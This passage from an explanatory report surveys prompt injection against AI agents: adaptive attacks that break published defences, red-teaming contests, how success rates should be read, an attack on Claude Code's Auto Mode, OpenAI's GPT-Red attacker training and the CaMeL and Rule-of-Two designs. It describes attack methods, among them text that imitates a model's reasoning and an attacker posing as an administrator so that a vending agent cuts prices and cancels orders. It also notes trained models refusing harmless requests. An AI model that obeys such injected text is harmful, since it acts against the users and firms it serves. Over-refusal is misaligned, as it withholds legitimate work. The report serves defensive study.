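| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The standard attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A buyer who saw only the standard attack's result might have concluded that the model needed no defence.

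PIGuard held up best with Gemini, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as before. A filter can always lower the attack success rate by blocking more text, so that rate means little without a measure of how much legitimate work the filter prevents. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against careless or unskilled attackers.

Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget, such as several searches in parallel, would raise the rates for that model, but they did not test this.

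The other five defences did no better. AgentDojo's standard attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. They also got past Data Sentinel in every case, and the model then did the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended one.

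These figures come from different benchmarks, so they cannot be used to rank the twelve defences. Adapting existing kinds of attack to each defence was enough to break it, as it had been for the image defences that researchers broke between 2018 and 2020.

### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges, which were built on AgentDojo and covered ten models and five defences. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, but nobody told them which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

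Most individual submissions failed. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON looks very effective by that measure, but at least one attacker still beat it. In some other cases, submissions succeeded more often with a defence than without it. With Prompt Guard added to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the rise probably reflects who tried each challenge and what they had already learned.

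At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues recommend using both methods, and advise designers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand.

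### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that tested models themselves rather than defences added to them. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest, called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with government institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The contest had 41 scenarios, but the reported results leave out four from a trial round. The agents in the scenarios used office and household tools, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen.

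To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and give no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message. Before writing their text, participants could read the whole conversation and see which tools the agent had been using. They also knew exactly which action it had to take. A real attacker would have to guess or find out these things.

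The rates could also be too low. They mostly exclude attacks that did harm but left a trace in the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. Participants also could not send a follow-up message, and many were beginners whose failed attempts lowered the average. The rates are therefore not an upper bound on what a skilled attacker could achieve.

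The contest is more useful for comparing models. The organisers hid the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and the ranking stayed largely stable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports sharp differences between models, and notes that more capable models were not consistently more secure. Buyers therefore cannot rely on a model's general ability instead of a security test.

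The ranking does not hold for every kind of work. Most models were weakest when using tools, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was weakest when operating a computer through its screen, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded. The results also become outdated quickly. When Dziemian and colleagues later replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

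### From one attempt to many

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Opus 4.5, p is 0.005, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. After 1,000 attempts, it is more than 99%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, p is 0.085, and the chance reaches 50% within eight attempts.

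These results are only rough guides, because attempts are not independent. A given text may work almost every time in one scenario and never in another, however often it is repeated. When CAISI repeated attacks with five different goals 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had had an independent 57% chance of success, every attack would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

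Successful attacks were clustered in the Arena results too. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success and attempts were spread evenly, attackers should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in 13.

Participants improved their attacks by adjusting their texts after each failure and reusing what worked. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes an earlier contest with 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents. Nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

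Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had first worked against, and those against the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. The 0.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 therefore mostly measures how hard it was to find a working attack. An attacker who has found one and sends it to many firms with similar assistants could succeed far more often than once in 200 attempts.

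### What zero successes can prove

A test with no successes does not show that the true rate is zero. Suppose a tester makes 720 independent attempts and all of them fail. The usual approach is to find the highest rate at which such a result would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁷²⁰ = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 0.0042, or about 0.4%. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than that, but only for attacks of the kind in the test. A rate of 0.4% would give an attacker about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

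The bound is weaker if the 720 attempts consist of 72 scenarios repeated ten times. If all ten repeats of a scenario always had the same result, the tester would effectively have only 72 observations, and the bound would rise to about 4%. The correct bound is probably between the original figure and 4%, since models do not respond identically every time.

### Auto Mode in Claude Code

Those numbers come from a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Code can run commands on a developer's computer, and it used to ask for approval before running many of them. In Auto Mode, a classifier decides instead, and blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user wanted. A separate check scans the material Claude reads for injected instructions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on most individual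 and team plans would start in this mode from 14 August.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Auto Mode with 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the rival tool Codex with a similar automatic reviewer.

An outside company ran the test, and Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand. The attacks were strong enough to work on a competitor's product. But Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the results. Nobody adapted them to the newer models or to Auto Mode, so they were closer to a fixed set of attacks than to the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

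The result is also only weak evidence that Auto Mode made a difference. With all permission checks switched off, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded an average of only 0.09% of the time. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average, so zero successes would be unsurprising even without Auto Mode.

The same announcement also reported failures. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 7% of the attacks even after Anthropic had improved it. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Auto Mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto Mode may well be safer than asking a busy developer to approve every step.

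#### Rehberger's result

On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported an attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, and Claude Code ended up running the attacker's code. Rehberger tried three variants five times each. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, two variants worked three times and one worked four times, for success rates of 60% and 80%.

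With only five runs, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. But even 15% is far above the 0.4% bound from the commissioned test.

The two results are compatible because Rehberger designed an attack for this product, and it was not among the 72 scenarios. It may also be a different kind of attack. Willison (2026) first presented it as a test of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but then agreed with a reader that Claude had never followed malicious instructions from the website. The attacker had arranged the files so that a reasonable-looking step had a harmful effect. A test that measures only whether a model follows malicious instructions could miss such attacks, even though they do the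 same harm to the developer whose computer runs the attacker's code.

In a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude detected the hostile program and issued a command to stop it, but Auto Mode's classifier blocked the command as dangerous. The classifier had already allowed the steps that started the program, each of which looked harmless.

#### Anthropic's reply

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which replied that Auto Mode was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic called it "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Anthropic did not answer a request for comment from The Register, a technology news site, and had made no public statement on the finding by 1 September, when The Next Web published its report. According to Crosley, Anthropic released a new version of Claude Code that day that narrowed what Auto Mode approves automatically,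 but did not claim in the release notes that this would stop Rehberger's attack.

The reply is consistent with the August announcement, which said that Auto Mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people still review high-stakes changes. It is less consistent with how Anthropic's staff had promoted the product. According to Rehberger's post, Boris Cherny wrote that layered defences could bring indirect prompt injection down to approximately zero on unseen attacks. Willison reported that Cat Wu had told an audience that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". A developer could reasonably have concluded from these statements that Auto Mode was a security guarantee, although Anthropic later said it was not.

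### What a published rate tells a buyer

A high attack success rate is stronger evidence that a product is weak than a low rate is that it is safe. If attacks succeed 80% of the time in a fair test, the product has a serious weakness, but a 0% rate shows only that those attackers failed with the knowledge and time they had. A product with a 3% rate against skilled people in a contest may therefore be safer than one with a 0% rate on AgentDojo's standard attacks.

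Published rates are most useful for comparing products that faced the same attacks, ideally in work similar to the buyer's own. The comparison can still mislead if the testers developed the attacks on one vendor's model, or if a vendor has since changed its product. Both problems affect the comparison between Claude Code and Codex. The attacks came from work on a Claude model, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

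The probability that a particular firm will suffer a breach can't be read from any published success rate, because it also depends on how many hostile messages reach the firm's agent, how much attackers can learn from failures, and what the agent is able to do. The average of 57% in CAISI's repeated tests combined goals as different as sending a harmless email and running a malicious program. Running a malicious program had one of the higher success rates, but it requires an agent that can run programs. That result is therefore irrelevant to a firm whose assistant only reads and sends email, but matters more than the average to a firm buying a coding agent.

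## Training models to resist injected instructions: GPT-Red

Three of the twelve broken defences trained a model on example attacks, and all three failed against attacks that were not among the examples. OpenAI has since trained its models against GPT-Red, a language model that specialises in finding prompt injections and keeps inventing new ones. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that training on GPT-Red's attacks had made GPT-5.6 much harder to hijack.

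### Ranking the sources of instructions

The training builds on an idea from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which argued that prompt injection works because models often give a stranger's web page the same authority as the developer's system prompt. The paper proposed teaching models to rank the system prompt highest, then the user's messages, then text from tools such as search results. OpenAI later split the top rank in two, so its own system instructions now outrank those of developers.

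A model should still follow some instructions from below the top rank. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should do so. Wallace and colleagues called such instructions "aligned". To teach a model to follow them, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top rank. For "misaligned" instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. They treated every instruction in a web page or other tool output as misaligned.

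Training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way improved its defence against revealing its system prompt by 63% and its resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. The trained model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

### IH-Challenge

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) turned the hierarchy into an exact rule and a public set of training tasks. The rule starts with every response the model could give and goes through the instructions from the highest rank to the lowest, keeping only the responses that satisfy each one. If an instruction would leave no responses, the model ignores it. Suppose the system prompt says to answer in English, the user asks for one sentence, and a web page contains an instruction to answer in French. The first two instructions leave only one-sentence answers in English, so the model ignores the web page's instruction.

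This rule settles conflicts between instructions, but an injected instruction might not conflict with any other. If the user asks for a summary of new mail and a stranger's message asks the assistant to send a file to Anna, the rule, read literally, allows the assistant to do both. A model therefore also needs the stricter 2024 treatment of tool text, or a good sense of what the user wanted.

Each IH-Challenge task has a high-ranking instruction that is easy to follow, such as never revealing a PIN or always including a certain word, so a model that fails probably followed the wrong instruction rather than finding the task too hard. A short program checks the response, because a model in training can learn to exploit a language model judge's mistakes. An attacker model without safety guardrails writes the low-ranking message. It tests each draft on the current version of the model in training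 and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. The model in training earns a reward if its response to the final message passes the check.

Some tasks make a harmless request look forbidden, and the model loses its reward if it refuses. Without these tasks, the model scored 0.61 instead of 0.77 for helpfulness in safety-related conversations.

Guo and colleagues used the tasks to train GPT-5 Mini. The average share of attacks it resisted across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The share rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Science and mathematics scores hardly changed. In ordinary chat, the model beat OpenAI's older o1 in 66% of comparisons, down from 71% before the training, and a score for how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

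Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). Their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

The attacker model in this training did not learn. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and trained an attacker against it, and the attacker's success rate gradually rose. They ended by asking what would happen if both models were trained at the same time.

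### How GPT-Red learns

In 2025, OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to train attacker models to find weaknesses in its browser agent (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues describe a much larger project, which started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent OpenAI production model. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

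In each round, software picks an ordinary agent task, such as researching a question or fixing code, and one of several defender models to carry it out. The software lets GPT-Red change something the defender is about to read, such as an email, part of a web page or a few files. GPT-Red is given a malicious goal, for example to obtain simulated private data or delete a folder. It usually has access to the user's latest message and the original text, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The defender then continues its task with the final attack in place.

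GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack makes the defender do what the attack intended, but earns nothing if it breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker could not reach. The defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. If resisting were enough, a defender could score perfectly by stopping work whenever it read an email. Both models then learn from the result, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as the defender improves.

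In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker settled on a narrow style of attack. With several defenders, it learned to look for the weaknesses of each. Attackers trained against a defender that did not learn became good at beating that defender but were worse against others.

GPT-Red began with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later it wrote text that resembled a model's private reasoning before an answer, and the defender treated the attacker's conclusions as its own. This fits the earlier finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that models judge the source of a text more by its style than by its label.

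After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks and added them to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, alongside ordinary tasks. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for previous models. To test GPT-5.6 on attacks it had not seen, Wallace and colleagues sorted one collection by how often each attack worked, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also left all agentic coding tasks out of this training. OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, to keep its abilities away from attackers.

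### What the percentages count

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, according to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). These figures cannot be compared with the contest's published rates of 0.5% to 8.5%, which are shares of attempts rather than scenarios.

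GPT-Red leads partly because it can test drafts of its attacks. GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's training, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 even when both could test drafts. But Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

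GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The indirect rate is about 75 times as high and is more relevant to a firm whose agent reads third-party data. OpenAI averages these rates over all of GPT-Red's attempts, so the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red eventually succeeded could be much higher than 3.77%.

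GPT-5.6 did worse on the attacks and tasks that Wallace and colleagues had held out. The share of attacks it resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%, so in the worst case almost half of them worked. Wallace and colleagues had chosen many of these attacks for their strength, so the result does not predict everyday performance. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack that people had written for the Arena, but they had written those attacks to use against older models.

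### Newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Astra's resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a model of the same generation, matched Astra on direct attacks but resisted only 97.13% of indirect ones. Buyers therefore need the figure for the exact model in the product. Neither Astra nor GPT-6 Sol is still OpenAI's newest model, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

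OpenAI also had Gray Swan, which ran the Arena, test Astra with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests. Averaged over the harmful actions tested, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This confirms that Astra is more robust, but the rate fell by only about two-thirds, compared with 94% in OpenAI's own test.

Fixed tests are now almost useless for comparing these models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on known attacks through connected services. The older GPT-5.5 Instant had already done the same. OpenAI dropped the test from the Astra system card because recent models had nearly perfect scores.

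Anthropic publishes rates for its own adaptive attacker. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, in May 2026 that attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and in 0.5% with them. These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's, because the attackers, tasks and safeguards all differ. Newer Claude models did very well in the commissioned test of Claude Code described earlier, but nobody had adapted those attacks to them.

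| Model tested | Attack success rate | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% for GPT-Red, 13% for people | Scenarios in OpenAI's copy of the Arena |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | GPT-Red's direct attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | GPT-Red's indirect attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | GPT-Red's indirect attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | Sets of 15 attempts with at least one success, estimated from Gray Swan's attacks |
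| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | Sets of 15 attempts with at least one success, estimated from Gray Swan's attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them | Attempts by Anthropic's attacker on a browser agent |

### The comparison with image classifiers

GPT-Red's training has the same min-max structure as adversarial training for images, and the strength of the attacker matters in both. In OpenAI's experiments, models trained against an attacker that learns became more robust than models trained against a fixed one.

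But GPT-Red has no perturbation budget. It can write almost anything that would plausibly fit in the email or web page it controls, so the result cannot be stated as "robust to every change smaller than ε".

Adversarial training did not prove robustness for images either, but Mądry and colleagues had fair evidence that their attack was close to the worst possible within the allowed size of change to the image. There is no such evidence for GPT-Red. Its later versions generally beat defenders more often than earlier ones, and some of the strongest kinds of attack appeared only late in training, so longer training might well produce more of them.

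### Whether more training will be enough

The case for relying on training is that it has worked so far. Attacks that imitate a model's reasoning succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and about 4% against GPT-5.6. The outside test shows a large improvement from GPT-5.6 to Astra. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability, whereas image classifiers trained to be robust became less accurate on ordinary pictures. An automated attacker can also produce far more attacks than people can, and OpenAI expects each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker. If an assistant's mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, one successful attack in about 500 attempts may be acceptable.

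Simon Willison has long doubted that developers can solve prompt injection, but in June 2026 he wrote that the labs' training did seem to make such attacks much harder (Willison, 2026). He was discussing a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6.

The main objection is that a test using a developer's own attacker covers only the attacks that attacker can find. OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and then tested it with GPT-Red's evaluations, so the 0.21% rate partly reflects how well Astra learned to resist one attacker. GPT-Red has had less practice with images and attacks spread over several messages. It also began as an OpenAI model, so it may share blind spots with the models it attacks.

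Opus 4.6 withstood 6,000 attempts by email but did much worse when operating a computer through its screen. In that setting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 57.1% even with them, according to VentureBeat. Newer models also do not always do better than older ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's older test of known attacks, down from 0.998 for the model before it.

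The falling rates are good evidence that the models have improved, but weaker evidence of how much risk remains. Gray Swan's 8.5% is probably a better guide to the remaining risk than OpenAI's 0.21%, because it draws on contests for which people outside OpenAI wrote attacks. But those contests took place months before Astra's release, so attacks designed for Astra might succeed more often. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and OpenAI plans to keep using human testers, monitoring and other safeguards. Willison still advises against deploying a model anywhere that a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

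## Limiting what a misled model can do: CaMeL

Training has made successful injections rarer, but no developer can show that it has stopped them. A deployer can instead assume that attackers will sometimes mislead the model, and use ordinary software to restrict what it can do. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its designers include Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had helped break many of the defences described earlier.

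### One request, step by step

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the paper's main example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. Other people may be able to edit those notes.

CaMeL uses two language models. The planning model reads the user's request, but never the notes, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The quarantined model reads the notes and picks out the name and the address, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

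| Step in the program | Result | Sources the interpreter records |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | The notes | The notes file |
| Have the quarantined model find the document's name | A file name | The notes file |
| Have the quarantined model find Bob's address | An email address | The notes file |
| Fetch the document with that name | The document | The user's drive, and the notes file through the name |
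| Send the document to the address | An email, if the policy allows it | All of the above |

An attacker might plant text in the notes that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. This text cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before any software opened the notes. But the program would send the document to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in the two-model arrangement, which Willison had proposed in 2023.

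CaMeL attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record its sources and who may read it. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A policy for email might require the recipient to be someone the user already trusts. The attacker's address fails that test, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it. If Bob's real address is not on the trusted list, the user has to approve that too.

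### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee formally. The guarantee combines control-flow integrity with policy enforcement. Control-flow integrity means that the agent's actions always follow a program based only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but cannot add a new one. Policy enforcement means that the interpreter applies the policy to every tool call. If the deployer writes no policies, only control-flow integrity remains.

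This guarantee holds however an attacker words the planted text, even if the quarantined model obeys all of it. But it does not ensure that a value is true. In the example, planted text could still make the assistant send Bob the wrong document, if the policy lets him read that document. It could also put a false statement into a summary. And because CaMeL trusts the user's request, it does not protect a user who pastes an attacker's text into that request.

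The guarantee also applies to only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent passed work to two others, and ran CaMeL on all three without policies. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The first agent's instructions to the messaging agent included text planted in the applicant database, so the messaging agent planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

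To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents pass instructions and untrusted data to each other through separate channels. On their benchmark for groups of agents, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Despite the 0.2% rate, a firm that connects several agents, each protected by CaMeL, cannot assume that CaMeL's guarantee covers the whole system.

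### Security and cost on AgentDojo

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports a test of CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. This is stronger evidence than the same result would be for a filter, because CaMeL's design already rules out new steps, and the test mainly checks that the software works as intended. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

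*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss with GPT-5.2. The agent completed 86.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without added defences and 36.5% with CaMeL in strict mode. In this mode, the interpreter also tracks indirect influence. For example, if an untrusted email determines whether a step runs, the interpreter treats that step's result as untrusted.

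Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss in CaMeL's original evaluation as comparatively modest. The later figures may be too pessimistic, since *SecureClaw*'s designers had to adapt the code to their test, and Choi and colleagues added checks on the agent's final answer. Better models may also reduce the loss, because they write better programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their own version of CaMeL only modestly reduced the number of tasks the strongest models completed.

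CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence. A firm that pays by the token would pay nearly three times as much for a typical task. It could reduce this cost by using a smaller model to read untrusted text, which is easier than planning. Willison adds that the smaller model could run on the user's own computer, so the company supplying the planning model would never receive the user's private documents.

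### Simpler rules

A deployer can get some of this protection without building an interpreter. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can reliably do this with current models, but argue that an agent built for one application can. They describe six design patterns for such agents and give CaMeL as an example of one of them, code-then-execute.

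| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through third-party data |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads untrusted data | The details of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer for the attacker's own document |
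| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans, and a model without tools reads untrusted text | The values that the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | The values in the program, unless a policy blocks them |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, say, a database query | The query |

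Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker needs all three to steal data through an agent, but does not need outside communication to delete files.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which also covers deletion, allows an agent to do at most two of the following in one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval. An agent can also switch between permitted combinations. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening the company's files.

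The NCSC warns that an injection can do as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the agency therefore advises against giving privileged tools to a model that processes email from outsiders. A general form of this advice is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While reading a stranger's email, an assistant could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do. Dongol's proof, described earlier, relies on a similar restriction.

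### The Rule of Two for an email assistant

Suppose an assistant summarises new mail, searches old messages and sends replies. It does all three things on Meta's list, so a spam message could make it forward private mail to a stranger. Meta describes three ways to prevent this.

The firm could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders. The assistant could not then help with messages from new customers, and a trusted colleague might still forward a stranger's text. The firm could instead deny the assistant access to private data, but then the assistant could not search the user's inbox. Finally, the firm could let the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. For most firms, this third option would probably interfere least with the assistant's work.

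A list of trusted recipients is not enough by itself because, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, an attacker could make the assistant email a colleague in the user's name and ask them to approve a sensitive action or ignore an alert. A person should therefore check messages to colleagues too. The firm also has to restrict the assistant's power to delete or move mail, which an attacker could use to hide a warning. It has to close less obvious ways for data to leave as well, such as the automatic loading of images that EchoLeak used.

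### Approval by a person

All of these designs sometimes depend on a user's approval. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL can cause "user fatigue", in which people who get too many requests start approving everything. Willison notes that this can happen to careful people, citing Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. The paid testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code failed to block most of the clearly dangerous commands.

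Approval works better when the user can easily judge the action. Someone who asks an assistant to send an email can usually check the recipient and text on a desktop screen, though less easily through a voice assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters. In their example of an assistant that manages files, users would have to approve many commands that only a computer expert could understand.

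A deployer can reduce fatigue by asking for approval only before actions with serious consequences. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) suggests working out the most consequential thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to make a separate decision. In one example, an agent that pays invoices finds that a subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing would commit the firm to a new contract, so the agent should have to ask for approval.

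In 2026, the controls vendors had documented in their products were mostly approval requests and restricted permissions, not the detailed data tracking that CaMeL uses. When Choi and colleagues tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, all three coding tools by default asked for approval before running any shell command. Auto Mode has since replaced this default on most Claude Code plans. Cline restricts permissions by limiting future AI workflows to read-only access. OpenAI's guide advises customers to require separate approval for sensitive actions, but this is not evidence of how OpenAI's own products work.

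### Tasks that outside text has to steer

Suppose a user asks an agent to work through a checklist from a supplier. The planning model cannot write the program without knowing what is on the list, but it loses its protection if it reads the list. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this a fundamental limitation of designs that keep the planner away from untrusted data. The user could read the checklist and give the agent each instruction, but the agent would then save them less work.

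Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a related problem, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write a program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, while CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo averaged about five tool calls and four branches. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen freely.

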